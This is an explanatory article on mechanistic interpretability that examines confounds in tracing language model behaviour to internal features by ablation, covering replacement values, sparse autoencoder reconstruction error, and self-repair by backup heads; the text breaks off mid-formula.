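# Confounds in tracing language model behaviour to internal features by ablation

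## How researchers trace a behaviour to features inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. One standard method is ablation, in which researchers remove a component of the network, run the network again and measure what changes. If the component was active while the model showed some behaviour, and the behaviour weakens after the removal, they often conclude that the component causes the behaviour.

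Ablation can mislead researchers about which component produces a behaviour. The component may respond to a word that usually accompanies the behaviour, so removing it may eliminate the word from the text without changing the behaviour. Removing the component may also disrupt the model so badly that it impairs many abilities, including the one under study.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Almost all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each part of a transformer as adding to a running total, a description that suits ablation work.

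The running total is the residual stream: one vector per token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. It starts as a list of numbers that the model looks up for the token at that position (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model). Each layer then makes two additions. With x for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step,

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

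The attention block consists of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then copies a transformed, weighted mixture of their contents into the current position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block consists of neurons and processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from the residual stream, then multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream.

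After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the residual stream (multiply the two entry by entry, then sum) is that token's score, or logit. A final formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a change to the stream at layer 10 can reach the logits by two routes. The direct path is through the unembedding, which converts the final stream, still containing the change, into logits. The indirect path is through later layers, which take the changed stream as input and compute different outputs. A feature can therefore make a word more likely even if no later layer uses it.

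Researchers use "feature" loosely for any unit inside a model that they think represents something. A single neuron is usually a poor candidate because it often responds to several unrelated things. This is because models seem to store more features than they have neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, an arrangement called superposition, which Zhang and colleagues describe. Many researchers therefore work with directions instead. A direction is a unit vector u, and the dot product h·u measures how much of it a residual stream vector h contains.

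A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate directions without labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, commonly with 16 to 128 times as many entries as h has numbers:

a = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the matrices W and offsets b to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty λ‖a‖₁, which keeps most entries of a at zero. The entry a_j is the activation of feature j, and the matching column of W_dec, v_j, is its direction. The objective does not involve meaning, so people name the features afterwards, often by looking at the passages where a feature is most active.

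### Select, ablate, name

A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, sometimes stops in the middle of a calculation, writes "wait" and rechecks the last few steps. In this example, a research team wants to find the feature behind this rechecking. The team, the feature and the figures are fictional.

The team starts by collecting 500 solutions in which the model rechecks its work and 500 in which it does not. It uses the count of "wait" per 1,000 words as its behaviour measure, the number that represents the behaviour in the experiment. Real studies use similar measures. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another, and measured it as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". They first compared this measure with the judgements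 of people and of GPT-4o, and found it acceptable for their purposes.

Next comes the ranking. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give the recipe in a clean form. For each text they take the feature's highest activation at any token. They then compute Cohen's d, with R for the texts that show the behaviour and N for those that do not:

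d = (mean_R − mean_N) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √( [(n_R − 1)s_R² + (n_N − 1)s_N²] / (n_R + n_N − 2) )

where n is the number of texts and s the standard deviation in each group. Cohen's d expresses the gap between two averages in units of their typical spread, so features with large and small activations become comparable. By convention 0.8 counts as a large effect. Ma and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest scores as candidates. In the invented case one feature stands out: its peak activation averages 6 in the rechecking texts and 2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups, so d = 2.

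Ward and colleagues built a direction by taking the average activation at positions linked to backtracking and subtracting the average over all the positions they sampled. The direction worked best when they took the activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, around the start of the preceding sentence. Some researchers instead pick the most active features. Zhang and colleagues use rankings by activation only as a first screen, because a later layer may cancel a strongly active feature.

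Then the team ablates. For a direction u, the usual operation, which Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applies to an open Llama model, is

h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product of h' with u is h·u − (h·u)(u·u), which is zero because u has length one. Everything perpendicular to u stays as it was. If h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h' = (0, 4). For an SAE feature researchers more often set its activation to zero, which amounts to h' = h − a_j v_j. This removes less, because other features may also contribute along v_j and their share remains. (Zero is only one of several values that researchers put in place of a removed activation.)

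Steering adds a direction instead of taking it out:

h' = h + αu

with α for the strength. Activation patching, the other common intervention, replaces an activation with the value it takes on a different input.

The effect of these formulas depends on where researchers apply them. If a researcher removes a direction at only one layer, later layers can write it back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) therefore projects its direction out at three points within every layer, so that the model cannot write to it anywhere. Location also matters when researchers ablate attention heads. In GPT-2 small, a matrix mixes the outputs of all heads in a layer before the result enters the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removed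 part of every head's output in that layer. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects from this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from a corrected version, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

In the invented case, the team ablates its feature and the rate of "wait" falls from 12 to 3 per 1,000 words. The team calls the feature the "self-correction feature" and publishes the result.

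In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. They trained an SAE on layer 13 and picked the three features with the greatest total activation while the model reasoned about easy maths problems. One was most active in passages of trial and error, and they labelled it "Reasoning Monitor". When they suppressed it, phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me" fell by about 19 per 1,000 tokens, as one would expect from the label.

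The output also became about five times as long and more repetitive, mathematical notation became much scarcer, and only 10% of solutions kept the required boxed final answer. A rate per 1,000 tokens can be misleading when the length changes this much. If the intact model used more than roughly 24 of those phrases per 1,000 tokens, the model without its "Reasoning Monitor" wrote more of them in total.

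### Four explanations for one drop

In the fictional team's results, a feature has d = 2 and the count fell by three quarters. At least four explanations fit both facts.

When active, the feature may cause later layers to recheck earlier steps, in which case "wait" is just how such passages tend to begin. The team's name for the feature implies this explanation.

A feature that appears to drive self-checking may only make the model write "wait". If the feature's direction lies close to the unembedding vector for "wait", its activity raises that token's logit through the direct path, and ablating the feature lowers it. The count of "wait" would then fall even if the model kept checking its sums after "let me verify", or with no opening phrase at all.

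The feature may only detect the word "wait". *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows in six models that SAEs contain features that respond to a single vocabulary item. Ma and colleagues point out that a detector for "wait" can score very well in a contrast between reasoning and other text. It scores well because the rechecking texts are the ones that contain "wait". Ablating a detector whose output no later layer used would not change the behaviour, so if the feature is only a detector, the drop in rechecking needs a further explanation. Perhaps one "wait" makes another more likely, and ablation makes the model lose track of the first. But detecting a word is hard to separate from producing it, since Cho and colleagues found that deleting a single-word feature lowered the logit of that same word in 178 of the 208 layer conditions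 they tested.

Finally, removing a feature may just damage the model. Text that degenerates into loops or fragments can lose "wait"s or gain them. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed another of their three features, the rate of "wait"-type phrases rose by about 34 per 1,000 tokens, while the variety of words fell by 63%. They interpret this as compensation, with the model producing extra signs of reflection because its main reasoning feature is blocked. That is possible, but a model stuck repeating stock phrases would produce the same figures, and the drop in vocabulary makes repetition the simpler guess.

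There is some evidence that the first two accounts each describe some real features. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, ranked 32,768 features of a distilled DeepSeek model by their estimated effect on the probability that "wait" comes next. They then steered the model with the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Many of the features that raised it quickly made the model repeat "wait" over and over, and the researchers' best guess is that these contribute to the word itself. Other features, mostly from the group that lowered the probability, changed the reasoning, making the model restart from an earlier step, express uncertainty or wrap up. These observations come from continuations of a single prompt, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common each kind of feature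 is.

Ward and colleagues tested whether their backtracking direction directly makes words such as "wait" or "but" more likely. They multiplied the direction by the unembedding matrix and found no appreciable push towards these words, even though steering with it made the reasoning model backtrack. This is evidence against a direct effect on word choice. It does not show whether the direction causes later layers to change the model's approach or only to produce the vocabulary of such a change, because the study mainly measured backtracking by counting words.

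All of these alternatives are confounds, in a slightly wider sense than the statistical one. In ablation work, a confound is anything other than the feature's claimed role that would produce the same difference in activation or the same drop in the behaviour measure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard case, in which A and B are correlated either because A causes B or because some third thing causes both. For example, activations at one layer might predict refusal only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both. Researchers usually rule this out by intervening, so that they set the activation themselves and the third thing no longer does. But an intervention inside a language model tends to change more than the researcher intended. Removing one direction can also remove part of other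 features that overlap with it, lower a logit directly, or put later layers in a state that did not occur in training.

### How much a claim asserts

"This feature is involved in rechecking" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Huang orders these meanings on a ladder with five rungs. For the invented feature, the rungs are as follows.

| Rung | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
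|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The feature is more active in texts with rechecking | The word "wait" may account for the difference |
| Decodability | Its activation is enough to predict rechecking in new texts | Later layers may make no use of it |
| Intervention effect | Changing the activation changes the behaviour measure | The change may be damage, or a side effect |
| Specific causal contribution | The change affects rechecking more than it affects unrelated behaviours | How the feature contributes |
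| Mechanistic role | The feature does an identifiable job in the computation that leads to rechecking | Whether the same account holds for other prompts and models |

For a single feature, a difference in average activation and decodability are closely related kinds of evidence. Suppose the feature's activations in texts with and without rechecking follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart (d = 2). In a random pair of texts, one from each group, the feature will be more active in the one with rechecking about 92% of the time. Moving from decodability to an intervention effect is a larger step, but researchers can take it quite quickly. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, demonstrated decodability by predicting which of two ways the Llama model would respond with 87% accuracy, before the model had written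 a word. Adding the corresponding direction to the activations then raised the rate of one response from 0% to 86%, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half. These are intervention effects, and generic damage is a less likely explanation for them because a random direction of the same size changed nothing.

The fourth rung is hard to reach. Huang found five heads in GPT-2 small whose removal hurt a word-copying task much more than removing random heads did. But removing the five heads also hurt arithmetic, and the difference between the effects on copying and arithmetic was not reliably larger than it was for random heads. Huang therefore claims only the third rung. Reaching the fifth rung requires knowing which inputs activate the component and what later parts of the model do with its output.

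A feature's rung on the ladder depends on how the behaviour is measured. A feature that only produces the word "wait" could reach the fourth rung for writing "wait" but only the first for rechecking. If the team measures rechecking by counting that word, more and better ablations will strengthen the wrong claim.

Papers often word their claims more strongly than their methods support. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder: association, intervention, and the counterfactual question of what would have happened in a particular case. On their account, a successful intervention on refusal lets researchers say that intervening on that component changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the component is *the* refusal mechanism. In a pilot study of 50 interpretability papers, they judged that 53.5% of 185 claims used language open to a stronger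 reading than the method supported, or 47% if purely conventional phrases are not counted. A language model made the initial classifications, and other models agreed with one another only moderately, so the exact figure deserves little weight. It also measures only wording, and a paper can overstate a sound result.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that the trouble lies in unstated assumptions. None of the ten papers they examined in detail had a section stating what must hold for its causal claims to follow. Five offered a validation result, such as the effect of an ablation, as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so these counts don't show how common the problem is across the field. Two of the assumptions they list for ablation apply to the fictional team. The first is that the ablation removes everything the model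 represents about the concept. The second is that the measured change reflects only the concept. For this team, the second assumption means that nine fewer "wait"s per 1,000 words are nine fewer occasions on which the model checked its work.

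## What replaces the activation that an ablation removes

The invented team removed its feature by setting the feature's activation to zero, and later layers still compute with that zero. The nine missing "wait"s could therefore come from the loss of the original activation or from the effect of the zero that replaced it. Every ablation has this ambiguity because it must put some value in place of the original activation.

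### Four common replacements

Let a be an activation on the current input and a' its replacement. For an SAE feature j with direction v_j, the ablated residual stream is

h' = h + (a'_j − a_j)v_j

which is how Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, define both zero and mean ablation. Setting a'_j to zero gives back the earlier formula, h' = h − a_j v_j. For an attention head or an MLP block, a and a' are whole vectors. Researchers mostly choose among four replacements.

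| Ablation | Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a' = 0 | What happens if the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean | a' = ā, the average of a over a reference dataset | How much does it matter that the activation varies between inputs? |
| Resample | a' = a(x*), the activation on a randomly drawn input x* | What happens if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Optimal | a' = c*, the constant that does least harm to the model's predictions | How well could the model do with no information from this component about the current input? |

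Suppose an activation is 3 on the current input and its dataset mean is 2. Zero ablation lowers it by 3 and mean ablation lowers it by 1. If the behaviour measure changes linearly with the activation, the component will look three times as important under zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits an activation into its reference mean and its deviation from that mean, here 2 and 1. Zero ablation removes both parts and mean ablation removes only the deviation, so neither result is a mistake. On an input where the activation is 1, zero ablation lowers it to 0 but mean ablation raises it to 2.

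Resampling depends on the draw. If the dataset contains five inputs with activations 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, resampling changes the 3 by anything from −3 to +1. The average change is −1, the same as for mean ablation, but many individual changes are larger. Over the whole dataset, with σ² for the variance, the average squared change is

mean ablation: σ² = 2

resample ablation: 2σ² = 4

zero ablation: σ² + ā² = 6

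Zero ablation makes the biggest change here only because the mean is well away from zero. (*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats all three methods as different doses of one intervention, with the data setting the dose.)

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less for most SAE features than for attention heads. A feature that has an activation of 6 on one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere has a mean of 0.06, so zero is both its usual value and close to its mean. Zero is not the usual output of an attention head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a component's output, and therefore includes a second run with mean ablation.

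### Inputs that later layers never received in training

Training adjusts the later layers to produce sensible outputs from the activations that ordinary text generates, but not from other activations. An ablation that produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training can therefore cause the general damage described in the last section, even if the ablated component had little to do with the behaviour being studied.

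An ablation can produce an abnormal activation even when the replacement value is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Replacing the first coordinate of the second point with that of the first gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each coordinate came from a normal activation. Resample ablation can produce abnormal activations in the same way. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in real networks, including replacing activations with SAE reconstructions. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

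Li and Janson go further and say that nearly any internal intervention makes activations depart from those that natural inputs produce, because the activations in one layer almost determine one another. So it is more useful to ask whether the departure matters. Grant and colleagues call it harmless for most claims if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it switches on pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. A pernicious departure can even produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

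The distance an ablation moves the activations is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. In an example Guo and colleagues chose as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completes a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing one SAE feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing another moved the activations only a quarter as far but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

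Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance to the nearest natural activation more systematically. In four language models, they planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, and then ran interventions meant to change the model's answer. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only by using them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance was worse than chance at identifying those interventions in all four models.

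Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of one search method's successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons. Liu and Chen had barred that method from using the most obvious directions. These results are some evidence that pernicious changes are less common than the geometry would allow. But the interventions they studied were ones that insert an answer, not ablations. Their check can also miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

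### Fitting the replacement to the model

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that an ablation should measure the best performance the model could have achieved without the component's information about the input. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any input in training.

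The choice of replacement activation can change the measured loss, as in a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead receives its activation from the other input, the classifier puts 100% on the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Only the first loss measures how much the component's information contributed.

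Optimal ablation tries to keep the deletion and reduce the spoofing. With M(x) for the model's normal output on x, it uses the constant

c* = argmin_c E_x[ D( M(x) ‖ M(x; a = c) ) ]

where E_x is the average over inputs and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. No replacement that ignores the current input can do better. Such a replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Li and Janson conclude that whatever zero, mean or resample ablation costs beyond the optimal constant is entirely spoofing.

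Each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small was ablated on sentences in which two people go somewhere, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other person. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of that from resampling and 11.1% of that from zero ablation. By this account, about nine tenths of the typical loss under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

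The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with that from counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from a matched prompt with different names and so disturbs little besides the information about names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The mean is the optimal constant if the output is linear in the activation and the loss is squared error. In other cases the best constant shifts towards the inputs on which the model is most sensitive. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a formula for this, for pruning neurons, by approximating the loss with a quadratic. Li and Janson's loss is at its minimum when the activation is intact, so the slope terms in that formula vanish and leave

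c* ≈ Σ k_i a_i / Σ k_i

where a_i is the activation on input i and k_i is how sharply the loss curves upwards as the activation moves away from it. With activations of 0 and 4, and curvatures of 3 and 1, the mean is 2 but the best constant is 1. For real components researchers find the constant by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts at the mean, takes up to 1,000 steps and stops early if the loss on validation data no longer improves.

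However, a fitted constant can hide a component's effect, because it can supply whatever the component does identically on every input in the dataset. Suppose the invented team's feature has an activation of 6 each time the model is about to recheck its work. If the team fits the constant only at those moments, the constant will be 6, and the ablation will change nothing even if rechecking depends completely on the feature. Mean ablation with the same reference data has the same flaw. Including moments when the model is not about to recheck would lower the replacement value and expose the dependence.

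Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, because a component that normally carries precise information may have no neutral value. The fitted constant may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. Still, a small loss under optimal ablation shows only that the model can perform the task without the component's information, which it may normally use.

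### A feature with one source, or none

The choice of replacement can decide whether there is a finding at all. In May 2026 an independent researcher, working on a home computer, described such a case on an online forum. The researcher had trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find out which attention head drives this feature, the researcher ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with a repeated word. These were the changes in the feature's activation:

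| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the feature's main source under zero ablation, but under mean ablation, removing any of these heads leaves the feature's activation about the same or slightly higher.

Head 3 might write nearly the same vector on every input, and that vector might happen to raise this feature. Zero ablation would remove the vector, while mean ablation would leave it in place. This is simpler than the researcher's explanation, which is that no head outputs exactly zero in training, so the network responds unpredictably when one does. That may be part of the cause, but the SAE reads the residual stream at the end of the same layer, so only that layer's MLP block could have responded unpredictably.

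Mean ablation doesn't rule out a role for head 3 either. The average came from the same repeated-word sequences, so it may contain some of the head's signal that a word has been repeated. Several heads may also each contribute a little, or any one of them may be enough on its own.

The qualitative result held for three separately trained SAEs, but the percentages come from a single run on one layer of one model, with one size of SAE and no resample ablation. Zero and mean ablation sometimes agree. When the researcher ablated head 6, a different feature in the same SAE fell by about 30% under both methods. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP block was the most important part of GPT-2 small for recalling facts under both methods. Running both takes little compute when testing which head drives a feature, and a disagreement suggests that the head's constant output needs closer study.

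### Removing one head, or a slice of all of them

A well-chosen replacement is no help if it goes in the wrong place. The last section mentioned that Huang found code which zeroed a slice of GPT-2's attention output after the heads had been mixed. The arithmetic shows why this doesn't remove a head. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces a vector z_i of 64 numbers. The model joins the 12 vectors end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix W, which amounts to

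output = z_1W_1 + z_2W_2 + … + z_12W_12

where W_i is the block of W that belongs to head i. Each term has 768 numbers, the full width of the residual stream, so every head can write to every entry. Setting z_3 to zero removes the third term and leaves the other 11 alone. Zeroing the third group of 64 entries in the output removes a piece of all 12 terms and leaves most of head 3's contribution in place.

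Removing a head is different from zeroing an entry of the layer's output. Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, z_1 = 2 and z_2 = 1, with W_1 = (1, 1) and W_2 = (1, −1). The output is (2, 2) + (1, −1) = (3, 1). Removing head 1 correctly leaves head 2's contribution, (1, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the output gives (0, 1), which is neither head's contribution.

Huang also compared the faulty and corrected code on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. The two sets of effects agreed even less than in GPT-2 small, with a correlation of 0.001, and the lists of the five most important heads again had no overlap. The mistake is easy to make because the slice has the right size and the code runs without an error. Huang's remedy is an automatic test, run before the experiment, which checks that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's slice of the input to W and leaves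 the rest of that input unchanged.

Fitted constants must also replace the activation before the mixing. Li and Janson replace the 64 numbers of z_i, because a constant fitted to the 768-number output could include directions that the head can never produce. Huang used only zero ablation, and notes that part of the measured effects could come from zero being an unnatural value.

### Keeping the SAE's error in place

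SAE features raise a related problem, because an SAE never reproduces the residual stream exactly. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the stream as

h = ĥ + ε

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is whatever the SAE missed. There are two ways to remove feature j:

subtract from the stream: h' = h − a_j v_j = (ĥ − a_j v_j) + ε

run on the reconstruction: h' = ĥ − a_j v_j

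Suppose the activation is h = (5, 2), its reconstruction is ĥ = (4.5, 1), and the feature contributes (3, 0). The error term is then ε = h − ĥ = (0.5, 1). Subtracting the feature's contribution from h gives (2, 2) and changes nothing else. Replacing h with the edited reconstruction gives (1.5, 1), which also removes the error term.

If researchers compare the second version with the intact model, they attribute the effects of both losses to the feature. In the invented case, "wait" might fall from 12 to 7 uses per 1,000 words when the model runs on the unedited reconstruction, and then to 3 when the team also removes the feature. More than half of the published drop would come from the SAE's error. The team could compare 7 with 3 instead, but it would be studying a model that already behaves differently from the intact one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses the subtraction, which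 leaves ε unchanged.

The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues report that it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs they trained, and that removing it from the residual stream "severely disrupts the model". *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that reconstruction errors can degrade a model as much as cutting its pretraining compute to 10%. The error is also systematic. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that its size on each token is highly predictable, because large SAEs do badly on the same tokens as small ones. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) finds that replacing activations with their reconstructions shifts the next-token probabilities considerably more than random changes of the same size do. The gap generally narrows when the random changes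 resemble real variation in the activations.

A high reconstruction score doesn't rule out such errors. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. A few entries of that model's residual stream take enormous values, so almost all of the variance lies along a single direction. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of the variance outside that direction.

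When ε is held fixed, any part of a concept that the SAE missed stays in ε and survives the ablation, so the measured effect may be too small. The effect can also be too large. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs often build the dominant direction from several features whose other components cancel, so ablating one feature can leave the others' components uncancelled. For example, two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 5, together contribute (6, 0). Ablating the first leaves (3, −4), which changes the second component from 0 to −4.

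In GPT-2 this explains most of the damage from the 50 features with the largest ablation effects. Delisle and Tan found that removing only the part of each feature outside the dominant direction caused 97.5% as much total damage as removing the whole feature. On average, 47 of those 50 features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random, and an effect that depends on the SAE's random start is weak evidence about the language model.

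The replacement rule also affected how many top-ranked features recurred in another SAE. When they ranked GPT-2's features by resample ablation at every token, only 4% of the top 50 recurred, compared with 83% when they resampled only at tokens where the feature was active. Restricting the resampling this way isn't a general solution, since the figure for Pythia-1.4B was 27.5%. Leaving out the few features that point even slightly along the dominant direction was simpler and worked in every model they tried it on. In GPT-2, this excluded 2.3% of features. The average damage from the new top 50 was about a seventh of what it had been, and 77.5% of them recurred.

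Delisle and Tan ran their ablations on the SAE's reconstruction. Subtracting a feature from the original residual stream preserves the reconstruction error ε but changes the stream by the same vector, a_j v_j, so keeping ε should not protect against broken cancellation.

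## When other parts of the model compensate for an ablation

Ablating a feature can leave a model's behaviour unchanged even when the feature normally contributes to it. Suppose the invented team ablates a second feature, and the model still writes "wait" 12 times per 1,000 words. This doesn't show that the feature plays no part in producing the word, because later layers may have compensated for its loss, or another feature may be able to do the same job.

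To see how this happens, it helps to separate two effects of an ablation. The direct effect is the change in a logit through the direct path alone, with the outputs of all later layers fixed at their normal values. The total effect is the change that appears when later layers are free to respond. Leaving out the rescaling step again,

total effect = direct effect + change in what later components add

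If a head normally adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, and later layers add 2 more than usual when the head is ablated, the logit falls by only 1. A researcher who measures only the total effect will estimate the head's contribution as 1.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case comes from GPT-2 small, on a task where one of two people gives something away and the model has to name the other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the answer to a few attention heads, called name movers, that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name, which they called backup name movers, began to do so. They also found negative name movers, which push against the right name, and guessed that these help the model hedge, because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

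McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that stop just before a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they calculated how much each layer added to the logit of the model's top answer through the direct path. Then they resample-ablated one layer at a time and recalculated these contributions.

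For most layers and prompts, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of input. In the examples shown, attention layer 20 added more to the answer's logit after an earlier attention layer was ablated, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP blocks, which often lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so an ablation there with a direct effect of 10 points would show a total effect of roughly 3.

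McGrath and colleagues use two toy functions to show why the ablation result alone is ambiguous. One component outputs x, which equals u when the model is intact. A later component reads x and adds f, giving y = x + f.

erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0

self-repair: f = 0 when x = u, but f = u when x = 0, so y is always u

Setting a component's output to zero leaves the result unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. Under erasure, the output never affected the result, so it is correct to conclude that the component had no net effect. That conclusion would be wrong under self-repair, because the component supplied the entire result until the researcher removed it and other parts of the model compensated.

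It is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for ablation, since nobody ablates it in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because their model compensated despite being trained without dropout. Dropout could still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggested that training itself might occasionally break components, which would reward robustness, but they called this conjecture.

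McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a simpler explanation for part of the self-repair in GPT-2. Head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) lowers the score of whichever token the model is about to predict. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict the right name less strongly, so head 10.7 lowers that name's score by less. This head and another negative name mover, head 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair. But McDougall and colleagues also found heads that had no large negative effect in the intact model and began contributing to the answer after the ablation, which looks more like a real backup.

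The broadest study is Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, and also tested other model sizes and families. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, so that the results would reflect the head's role. The rest of the model partly compensated for the ablation of many heads in the later layers.

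Rushing and Nanda traced some of this compensation to late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is ablated. Another part came from the rescaling step, in which the model divides the residual stream by its overall size before the unembedding. Suppose a head adds 6 to a token's score, everything else adds 4, and the model divides by 2, for a logit of 5. If removing the head also shrinks the divisor to 1.6, the logit becomes 4/1.6 = 2.5 instead of 2, even though no later layer has done anything differently. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

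### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that apparent compensation has a single mechanism. On their account, the components that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated component before the ablation, in proportion to its signal. Ablation weakens the signal, so the opposition weakens too.

A single ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only two measurements, one before and one after. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left between 478 and 598 pairs.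 They measured behaviour by the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one.

In each model they found one or two neurons, the "core", that carried much of the verdict. Giving the core the activations it has on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the total effect. With a(x) for a core activation on the current prompt, a(x') for its activation on the partner and v for whatever value an ablation puts in, the dose is

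m = (a(x) + a(x'))/2

Δ = a(x') − a(x)

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

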